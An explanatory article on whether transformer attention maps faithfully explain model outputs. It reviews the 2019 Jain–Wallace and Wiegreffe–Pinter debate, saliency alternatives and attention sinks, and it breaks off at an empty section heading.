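# Attention visualisation as an interpretability tool: when attention maps help readers and when they mislead

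## What an attention map shows and what it leaves out

An attention map is a picture of the attention weights that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, computes as it processes a text. Each weight is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much one piece of the text draws on another at one point in the computation. Researchers usually plot the weights as a grid, with colour showing their size, and read it to find out which words mattered to the model. The practice is at least as old as the transformer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, included examples in an appendix and suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret. *In Transformer We Trust* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026), a review of how far transformers deserve trust, reports that people still use attention weights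 widely for debugging, although researchers dispute whether the weights explain a model's decisions.

### From text to grid

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words (in image models, patches of the picture). It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel, and a component that transforms the vector at each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes moving information as the basic function of a head. Each head computes its own attention weights, so each has its own map.

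The computation inside one head fits on a line:

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token. The head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices learned in training to produce a query, a key and a value, which are the token's rows in Q, K and V. The head uses the query when the token is receiving information, and the key when other tokens may draw on it. The value is the content those tokens would receive.

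QKᵀ gives each pair of tokens a score, the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by the square root of d, the number of entries in a query or key (64 in the original model), because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. They suspected that large scores would push the next step, the softmax, to an extreme at which training hardly makes progress. The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the result by the total for that query, so that each query's weights are positive and sum to 1. Finally, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the products. When researchers write that a token "attends to" another, they mean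 that the weight between the two is large.

Models that write text one token at a time must not draw on later tokens. They usually enforce this with a causal mask, which sets the scores for all later tokens to minus infinity so that the softmax turns them into zeros. On a grid with queries as rows and keys as columns, everything above the diagonal is therefore empty, and a text of N tokens fills N(N+1)/2 of the N² cells. The top left corner tends to be bright because the weights in each row add up to 1 and the first few rows have very few cells to divide that total among. The first row has only one cell, so its weight is always 1, whatever the text. BERT, the 2018 Google model used in much of the early work, has no causal mask and fills the whole grid.

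### A bright cell with a small effect

Suppose the text is "The keys vanished", and one head computes the attention row for the last token. That token's scores with the three tokens are 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each score gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each result by their sum, 11.11, gives the weights. Suppose also that the three tokens' value vectors have lengths 0.1, 2 and 1.

| Token | Score | Weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
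|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| keys | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 |
| vanished | 0 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

The map shows only the third column. "The" contributes least, about a seventh of what "keys" adds, but a reader of the map would conclude that the head draws mainly on it. The last column is a better approximation, but still an approximation, because the head adds vectors, and two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel.

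To measure how often this happens in a real model, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and recorded the weights and the lengths of the value vectors separately, taking each length after the last matrix multiplication in the head. Within a head, the lengths typically varied modestly, from 0.78 to 1.22 times the average. For ordinary words, they had almost no relation to the weights. For the separator that BERT places between passages, however, the rank correlation was −0.69, so the separator's largest weights tended to fall on its shortest vectors. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. The map is therefore most misleading in its most prominent cells, including those for attention sinks, which are tokens that collect a large share of the weight although they carry little information about the text.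 *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) reports a similar bias in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, where tokens with low weights could have much longer value vectors. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

A head's attention weights also cannot always be recovered from its output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a text has at least two more tokens than the value vectors have entries (64 in BERT), infinitely many other sets of weights would give the same output. In such a text, some value vectors are combinations of others, so weight can shift among them without changing the result. The map still accurately shows the weights the head computed, but part of its pattern may have no effect on the output, and that part grows with the length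 of the text.

### What happens before and after

The axis labels can also mislead. In the first layer, a column labelled "keys" does represent the word "keys", but in later layers the vector at that position also holds information that earlier heads have moved there. Brunner and colleagues estimated the mixture in BERT by measuring how sensitive each position's vector was to small changes in each input token. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. A weight in a late layer therefore links two mixtures, and the words on the axes identify only their positions. The labels still have some value, because in the last two layers the original token was the largest single contributor at about 70% of positions, and a simple learned transformation could recover 93% of the tokens from the final layer.

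The map also doesn't show why a weight is large. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the dot product is a single number, which conceals how the two tokens interacted to produce it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and ends after a second "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". Important heads put weight on the first "Sally", but this doesn't explain why they picked that token over the others. Kamath and colleagues split the scores into contributions from features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that stand for recognisable concepts. They found that the heads responded partly to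 names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles.

They then checked this with a causal test, which changes part of the model or its input and measures the effect on the output. Researchers call the change an ablation when it removes or neutralises part of the model. When they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on the token "Sally", only in the keys of the relevant heads, the model stopped copying the name and predicted generic aunts' names. Lee and colleagues ran a comparable test on a small head trained on an artificial task. Swapping the parts of two keys that encoded the task's two known features moved all of the attention from one token to the other, while swaps along random directions moved much less. Such work is recent, and in full-sized models it explains only selected examples. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and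 colleagues (2026) still treat the reason for each head's attention as something to work out anew when tracing how a model solves a task.

An attention map also doesn't show what happens to the information after a head moves it. Each head adds its output to a running total at its position, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Later layers read from that total and may use what the head added, leave it unused or overwrite it. Later layers also complicate causal tests. Kamath and colleagues had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads to get their result, and they suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer makes up for it. If ablating a head leaves the output unchanged, that is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using the head.

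Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how much these gaps matter. They trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural, as after "the key to the cabinets". Then they replaced the tokens of each sentence one at a time with an "unknown" marker and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. If attention weights show what matters, replacing the tokens with the largest weights should change that probability most. The rank correlation between attention weight and change in probability was 0.69 in the first layer, 0.10 in the second, slightly below zero in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last. These are averages, and the correlation varied widely between sentences.

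Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention rollout, which multiplies the grids of successive layers together to relate the result to the input tokens. It corrects for the part of each vector that passes through a layer unchanged. At the top layer, rollout reached a correlation of 0.71. But on a larger model that classified film reviews, neither the raw weights nor rollout correlated much with a gradient-based measure of importance (0.12 and 0.13 at best). Rollout also needs adjustment for models with a causal mask, because it otherwise favours the first tokens of the text.

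### Too many numbers for one picture

For a single text of N tokens, a model computes layers × heads × N × N attention weights. BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, which gives 384 maps. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes a family of language models from Meta, lists 32 layers of 32 heads for the smallest version and 126 layers of 128 heads for the largest, or 1,024 and 16,128 maps. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the smallest model's maps have just over a billion cells and the largest model's about 16 billion. The causal mask empties about half of these cells, but that still leaves too many to show on a page or screen. A different prompt also produces different weights.

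So every published figure shows either selected heads or an average over heads. Selection raises the question of how many heads the researcher looked at before choosing the one in the figure. Averaging can hide an important head. If one head puts all its weight on a token and 31 others put none there, the average weight is only about 0.03. Averaging can also hide which heads link two tokens, as in another case from Kamath and colleagues. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. One set of heads linked the colour to "banana" when the colour matched the fruit, and a different set linked them when it didn't. An average over all heads could show much the same link for both questions, although the model answers yes to one and no to the other.

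BertViz, an open-source tool by Jesse Vig, set the pattern for displaying attention weights. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes its three views. The head view, which builds on a 2017 program by Llion Jones, prints the text twice, in two columns, and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Thicker lines mean larger weights, and colours distinguish the heads. The model view is a table of thumbnails, with a row for each layer and a column for each head, and clicking on a thumbnail enlarges it. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (Vig and Belinkov, 2019) explains how to read the shapes in these thumbnails. Horizontal stripes mean that tokens attend to their own position, a triangle means that they all attend to the first token, and a few sharp lines suggest a specific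 relation between words. The neuron view shows the queries, the keys and their products entry by entry for a single row of attention weights. None of the three views shows value vectors, which Vig named as something to add. The tool's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, documents the head and model views as single function calls, so such figures are very easy to produce.

In one of Vig's examples, GPT-2 continued a sentence about a doctor and a nurse as if "she" were the nurse and "he" the doctor. One head's attention map linked "She" strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor", and Vig concluded that the head may be a source of gender bias. The head view is a quick way to find a reasonable lead like this. But Vig did not disable the head to see whether the continuations changed, and he cautioned in the same paper that attention may be of limited value for explaining individual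 predictions.

### Faithful and plausible

The doctor-and-nurse figure is persuasive because it agrees with what a person would expect. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. The two are easy to confuse, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but has nothing to do with the model's computation.

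An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People who saw it would make better decisions because they would learn to distrust the maps that highlight punctuation, but none of the maps would show anything true about how the model decided. For the same reason, asking people whether an explanation looks good cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered, to be checked by erasing the parts it marks as important and seeing whether the decision changes. They do not expect any method to pass every such check, and would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs. The layer-by-layer figures from Abnar and Zuidema support this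 approach, since in that one small model the raw weights were a fair guide in the first layer and close to useless in the third.

Any attention figure therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the weights indicate anything about the cause of the output. Answering this requires a causal test, because the map contains no information about effects. The second is whether the drawing, be it a flat heatmap, a three-dimensional plot or a line plot, lets a reader see what the weights are. Comparing the drawing with the underlying numbers can settle much of this.

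## Highlighted words in text classifiers: the dispute that began in 2019

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output began with text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories such as positive and negative film reviews. Researchers shaded each word of a review according to its attention weight and presented the darkest words as the reason for the classification. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged this practice with the example of a review that called a film a waste of time. The model gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive, and the shading highlighted "waste". When Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights, so that the shading highlighted "was" instead, the output was still 0.01.

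Most of the models in the dispute were BiLSTMs rather than transformers. A BiLSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. It serves as the encoder, producing one vector for each word. A single attention layer then gives each vector a weight and adds up the weighted vectors, and a final layer uses the sum to classify the text. Each text therefore has only one row of weights, which can be shown as shading over the words.

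### Weak correlations and alternative weights

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They trained models on ten sources of data, covering classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Jain and Wallace compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in the word's input, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of words two rankings put in the same order. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. A τ of 0.4 means that,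 ties aside, the rankings agree on 70% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The table shows the average τ between attention and each measure, with a separate figure for each category in two-category tasks.

| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, model without a BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
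| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes (hospital discharge summaries) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The last column comes from a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer. Its much higher figures suggest that the encoder causes most of the mismatch. A BiLSTM's vector for "waste" contains information from the surrounding words, so a weight on that vector is not a weight on "waste" alone.

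τ covers every word in the text, including many irrelevant ones whose order is arbitrary, and Jain and Wallace accepted that this could lower the figures. But the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two measures agreed with each other more closely than either did with attention, by 0.2 or more on average. Jain and Wallace also conceded that agreement might be better among the few highest-ranked words, and that nobody has established how high the correlation should be.

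Next they shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was 0.006 for the "waste" review. Across the datasets, shuffling made little difference in many texts even though one word held most of the weight. Then, for each text, they searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering).

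They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ Σ αᵢ ln(αᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ βᵢ ln(βᵢ/mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the average of a word's two weights. If the sets are identical, every ratio is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so the divergence is 0. If the sets have no words in common, each word's average is half its weight in the set that contains it, so every ratio is 2. The divergence is then ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the maximum for texts of any length. If one map gives 0.9 to "waste" and 0.1 to "time", and another gives 0.9 to "was" and 0.1 to "time", their divergence is 0.9 × ln 2, or about 0.62.

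For many texts in the study, the search came close to 0.69. The clearest exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the output a great deal, and the search found only alternatives fairly similar to the original weights. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few strongly indicative words decided these cases, so the model had to attend to them.

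### Removing items from the sum

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) ran a more direct causal test. They set chosen attention weights in trained classifiers to zero and scaled up the others to sum to 1 again, so each classifier had to decide using only the remaining vectors. Because they did this after the encoder had run, those vectors kept any information they had picked up from the removed ones. The test therefore covers only the attention layer, so it sets a minimal standard for an attention map.

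Their main models assigned attention to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences in each document, and the tests used the sentence weights. Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one, and in most of the exceptions the two weights were close, so the weights carried some information about importance. But removing the top sentence changed the predicted class for only 9% of questions from Yahoo Answers, 10% of Amazon and Yelp reviews and 14% of IMDB reviews, compared with 2% to 5% for a random sentence. Redundancy may partly explain these low rates, since a question about sport can mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

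Serrano and Smith therefore also removed items one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, until the model's classification changed. They compared this with removing items in order of their gradients, which measure how much a small change in each weight would change the model's confidence. If attention identifies what a classification depends on, a few removals should change it. For ten of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order took fewer removals than the attention order in more than half of the texts. In models with a single attention layer over hundreds of words, the classification often stayed the same until a large share of the text had been removed, so removing only the few dark words in an attention map would often not have changed it.

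The encoder again made a large difference. Classifications changed sooner in models whose encoder mixed each word only with its two neighbours on either side. Without an encoder they changed sooner still, and attention did about as well as the gradient, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance.

### Four tests in reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the weak correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for these weights separately for each text and inserted them into a trained model, but no model had learned to produce them. The average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights while keeping one output steady, and Wiegreffe and Pinter did not find its success surprising. They proposed four tests and ran them on classification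 tasks from the original study.

Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether the models needed attention at all by training versions with equal weights on every word. They scored the models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, but it fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. They dropped the two news datasets because they considered weights a model doesn't need a poor test of whether attention weights explain its predictions. 20 Newsgroups had produced Jain and Wallace's lowest correlations.

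The second test measured how much attention varies between models that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting values for training. On SST, eight such models produced similar attention weights. On diabetes cases with a negative verdict, the weights varied widely. Retraining alone can therefore produce very different weights for those texts, which makes such differences less remarkable than they look.

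In the third test, a simple model that processes each word separately used frozen attention weights taken from a BiLSTM. If those weights were arbitrary, they should not help it. In the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether a whole model could learn alternative weights. They trained a second BiLSTM to match the first one's predictions while making its attention as different as possible, with a parameter controlling how strongly training rewarded the difference. They then gave this adversarial model's weights to the simple model. The table shows the simple model's F1 scores with each set of weights.

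| Dataset | Equal weights | Weights it learned itself | Weights from the original BiLSTM | Weights from the adversarial BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDB | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the original BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself on all four datasets, although the gain on SST was tiny. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that the BiLSTM's weights reflect something real about the importance of words.

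The adversarial training also succeeded, which supports Jain and Wallace. On all four datasets, a trained model could match the original's F1 score with an average attention divergence between 0.41 and 0.51. Moving about 59% of the attention weight to words that previously had none would produce a divergence of 0.41. Larger divergences lowered F1 on some tasks. On diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.65, while on IMDB it was still 0.905 at 0.62. On SST, the attention could change almost freely. Overall, changing the attention made the trained models copy the original's predictions less accurately than the text-by-text search had suggested.

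The adversarial weights guided the simple model poorly on every dataset except anemia. The adversarial IMDB model scored 0.905, but the simple model scored only 0.700 when given that model's weights, well below its score with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the alternative maps are not as good as the originals. Their argument has a gap, because a BiLSTM can carry information from "waste" to the vector for "was" and put its weight there. Those weights would be useless to a model that sees each word separately, even though they would accurately mark where the BiLSTM's evidence was. Testing weights on the simple model can therefore show that they fall on informative words, but not that the BiLSTM's prediction depended on those words.

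### An explanation or the only explanation

Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the classifier's verdict. But a second attention map with the same output counts only against the claim that the model needed the words in the first map. It leaves open whether the model used them. Similarly, a court that convicts a defendant on the word of one witness has relied on that witness, even if another witness, whom nobody called, would have said the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter make this distinction between use and need when they call attention "an explanation; not the explanation".

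A reader who sees "waste" shaded will probably conclude that the verdict would have been different without that word. This defence does not support that conclusion, and the alternative maps count against it. The random shuffles are stronger evidence against it than the search, because a search may turn up rare exceptions. If almost any arrangement of the weights gives the same output, a reader can learn little about the output from the arrangement. Testing whether the verdict depended on "waste" requires a different experiment, in which one removes the word and runs the model again.

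The two papers are closer in substance than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the attention layer might be unlikely ever to produce their alternative weights, and that some readers might be satisfied with one sufficient explanation among several. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that their adversarial models should worry anyone who looks to attention for a single faithful explanation. Mondal and Jagtap overstate this evidence when they write that alternative distributions fundamentally undermine attention maps as causal explanations.

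*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the literature that followed. Some of it adds to the case against altering weights. Ju and colleagues, for example, argued that a model with altered weights no longer counts as a trained model. Neely and colleagues questioned the correlations, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted. They compared several standard explanation methods, found little agreement among them, and concluded that agreement between methods is a poor criterion. If so, a low τ between attention and gradients could reflect a flaw in either. Serrano and Smith's removals avoid this problem because they measure the effect on the verdict directly. The survey also reports that Pruthi and colleagues trained models to assign low attention weights to words the models still used.

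### The case for saliency methods

In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone should use attention to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, which was the goal in most of these papers. The intended user was usually a developer, who needs a faithful explanation more than a plausible one. Researchers had already designed saliency methods for that goal. These methods score each input word by its effect on the output and usually account for the whole computation, whereas an attention weight describes one step in it.

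The simplest saliency method is the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a word. Multiplying it by the word's input vector estimates what the word contributed. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of steps from a neutral input to the real one. Occlusion blanks out a word and measures the change in the output. Most of these methods take little computation, and the gradient needs only one line of code. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers tested attention by comparing it with gradients, when they could have used the gradients in the first place.

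Bibal and colleagues replied that models learn attention anyway, so it would be convenient if it could also serve as an explanation. They added that the debate had prompted work on making attention more faithful. Neither point is a reason to prefer an ordinary model's attention weights.

But saliency methods have weaknesses too. Bastings and Filippova noted that blanking out words produces texts unlike any the model saw in training, so the model's confidence may drop because the input is odd. In a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, cited in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Many of the methods also assume that adding up separate contributions from the inputs approximates the model, but *Attention Mechanisms Don’t Learn Additive Models* proves that transformers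 cannot represent such additive functions. Bastings and Filippova's preference still has some theoretical support. *Attention Meets Posthoc Interpretability*, a mathematical study of a simple attention-based model, found that methods applied after training capture more useful information than the attention weights alone.

### From BiLSTMs to transformers

None of the three 2019 studies tested a transformer, and their results apply only partly to transformers. In a BiLSTM classifier, the encoder moves information between words before the attention layer, which helps explain why equal weights can work nearly as well as learned ones. In a transformer, the attention heads move that information. Consistent with this difference, Bibal and colleagues report that Vashishth and colleagues found that altering the learned weights seriously harmed performance in networks built on self-attention, which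 transformers use, and in tasks with two texts, such as translation. One therefore shouldn't expect a transformer to withstand shuffled weights as the BiLSTMs did.

The mixing of information is a bigger problem in transformers, because it happens in every layer. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) scrambled the input vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the maps still looked as if they followed the grammar of the text. They judged this by eye, but it is a useful warning that a map can look sensible when the words on its axes no longer match the vectors underneath. They also concluded more broadly that vectors in later layers no longer correspond to particular words. That is too strong for BERT, because Brunner and colleagues recovered many tokens from its final layer.

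In transformers too, the softmax keeps attention weights from being negative, so shading cannot distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. In a review that a model classifies as positive, a darkly shaded "dull" may be lowering the score. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the most heavily weighted inputs and checked whether the model's confidence fell, as it should if those inputs supported the prediction. They ran the test on BiLSTM-style classifiers, convolutional networks and transformers that answer questions about images. Raw attention was among the worst of the nine methods tested, and multiplying attention by its gradient, which can be negative, reduced the errors considerably.

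*ICE* (2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the 2019 experiments. Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each text, they kept the 20% of tokens with the most attention, averaged over all heads and layers, and deleted the rest. They then checked how often these tokens preserved the prediction better than a random selection of the same size, so 50% is chance level. On IMDB reviews, the figure was 94.9% for Qwen 2.5 and 44.0% for GPT-2.

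The result also depended heavily on how they removed the other tokens. For Llama 3.2 on pairs of sentences, attention beat the random selections 86.4% of the time when they deleted the other tokens, but only 42.6% of the time when they replaced them with passages from other texts. On IMDB, switching from deletion to replacement raised the figure from 71.3% to 91.8%. The wording of the prompt also affected the result. Across five prompts for the same SST task, GPT-2's figure ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. A single score for how faithful attention is would therefore mean very little.

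Basu and Chakraborty's results also complicate the case for saliency methods. When they deleted the tokens that weren't highlighted on SST, attention did better than the gradient for all seven models. They didn't test integrated gradients on these models, so the comparison covers only a basic form of saliency. In three of the models, they found no correlation between faithfulness and how well the highlighted words matched the words people marked as reasons.

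In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax in every head of four language models. This increased the attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. The change had no clear effect on GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama 3.2 models, seemed to harm the larger one, and had mixed effects on OPT-1.3B that roughly cancelled out. But in OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions damaged predictions more than replacing the same number of content words at 16 of the 21 distances tested. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive", and that these words contribute through the information in their vectors, whatever share of attention they receive.

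That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. They ran each Llama model only twice, and they confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back, although the missing effects they reported were at distances of 40 to 90. Changing every head at once also gives little evidence about any single head, and Kamath and colleagues' Aunt Sally test did change a prediction through selected heads.

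There is also reason to expect some relation between attention and causal effects. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) points out that in a model that reads images, the weight on a region scales what that region adds to the vector of the text being written. Measurements pooled from many attention maps can therefore help predict what removing the region would do. The relation is only approximate, partly because changing the region also changes the weights. For mapping important words, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that methods combining attention with gradients generally do better than attention alone. Serrano and Smith had similarly found in 2019 that removing items in order of weight times gradient often changed the model's decision with the fewest removals.

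## Bright spots that carry little information: first tokens in text and background patches in images

In the attention maps of most recent language models, the first column is bright in many heads, whatever word the text begins with. Maps of image models often show a few bright specks on an empty sky or a blank wall. These bright cells are attention sinks, so their brightness usually doesn't mean that the language model relies heavily on the opening word or that the image model has found something in the sky.

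Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, ran ten ordinary sentences through LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. In the third layer, the first token received 89% of the attention, averaged over all heads and queries. The causal mask accounts for some of this, since the first token can attend only to itself. But in a ten-token sentence, heads that spread their attention evenly would give the first token only 29%.

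### Why heads attend to the first token

The usual explanation starts with the softmax, which makes each query's weights sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. For example, a head that links pronouns to names has nothing useful to move when the current token is a comma, but it still has to distribute all of its weight.

If ten tokens each have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.1, and the head adds the average of ten irrelevant value vectors to the comma's position. If an eleventh token has a score of 5, it gets 94% of the weight, because e⁵ is about 148, and the other ten share 6%. The head then adds almost nothing if the eleventh token's value vector is short. BERT's separator has both a high score and a short value vector. In a model with a causal mask, the first token can play the same role in any text, because it is the only token that every query can attend to.

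Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, linked sinks to "massive activations", a few numbers in a model's token vectors that are thousands of times larger than the rest. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest number was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. In the short texts they plotted, at most four of about 40,000 numbers were this large, always at the same two entries of the vector and only for the first token and the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token had massive activations, while in Mixtral-8x7B words like "and" and "of" could have them too.

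When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero in the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no such effect. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 other texts left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.94%. The model therefore needs these activations, although they carry almost no information about the text it is processing.

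In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the tokens with massive activations, starting in the layer after those activations appear. For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", these sinks are "Summer" and the first full stop. Sun, Chen and colleagues separated what the two sinks contributed to attention at each position from what all the other tokens contributed. The sinks' contribution was nearly identical at every position and very similar for other texts. A sink can therefore add a constant, although the simple explanation suggests that it adds nothing.

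If models use sinks to produce a constant, they should need massive activations less when the constant is built in. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model in which each head had an extra learned key and value that did not belong to any token. It performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations. The researchers lacked the computing resources to try this on larger models.

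### From a spike to a bright column

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the steps from a massive activation, which they call a spike, to a sink. The spike usually arises in one or two early feed-forward layers, the components that transform each position separately. The response of these layers grows with the square of how closely the token's vector matches one direction. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same transformation to it in every text, and the resulting vector almost always matches that direction. In seven models, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike when placed first, but the same tokens rarely did so in later positions.

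The spike then stays in the residual stream until one of the last layers cancels it. In between, it affects every attention layer through normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before the head computes queries, keys and values. Leaving out a learned scale, the usual formula is:

RMSNorm(h) = √d × h/‖h‖

Here d is the number of entries in the vector h, and ‖h‖ is its length. Take two tokens with the vectors (1000, 500, 1, −2) and (1000, 500, −3, 1), which differ only in their last two entries. After normalisation, the vectors are about (1.79, 0.89, 0.002, −0.004) and (1.79, 0.89, −0.005, 0.002). The spikes have made the two tokens almost indistinguishable, so their keys are almost the same too. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match this fixed key better than they match other keys, and the map shows a bright column.

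To find out which of these steps are necessary, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changed one part of the design at a time. The table shows some of the results. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The sink ratio measures how common sinks are among the heads.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
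|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalisation replaced by a function of each entry alone | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head that depends on the current token's vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Keys with 8 entries instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Training only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

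The second and third rows show that sinks can form without large spikes. In the last row, the spikes are ten times larger than usual and sinks are much rarer. The gate is the most informative change because it lets a head reduce its own output directly. With a gate, the model hardly used sinks and predicted text just as well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that a sink is a learned substitute for a gate. They also think sinks help some heads ignore distant tokens and concentrate on nearby ones, which would explain why sinks became rare when training left out short contexts.

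### Disagreements about the cause

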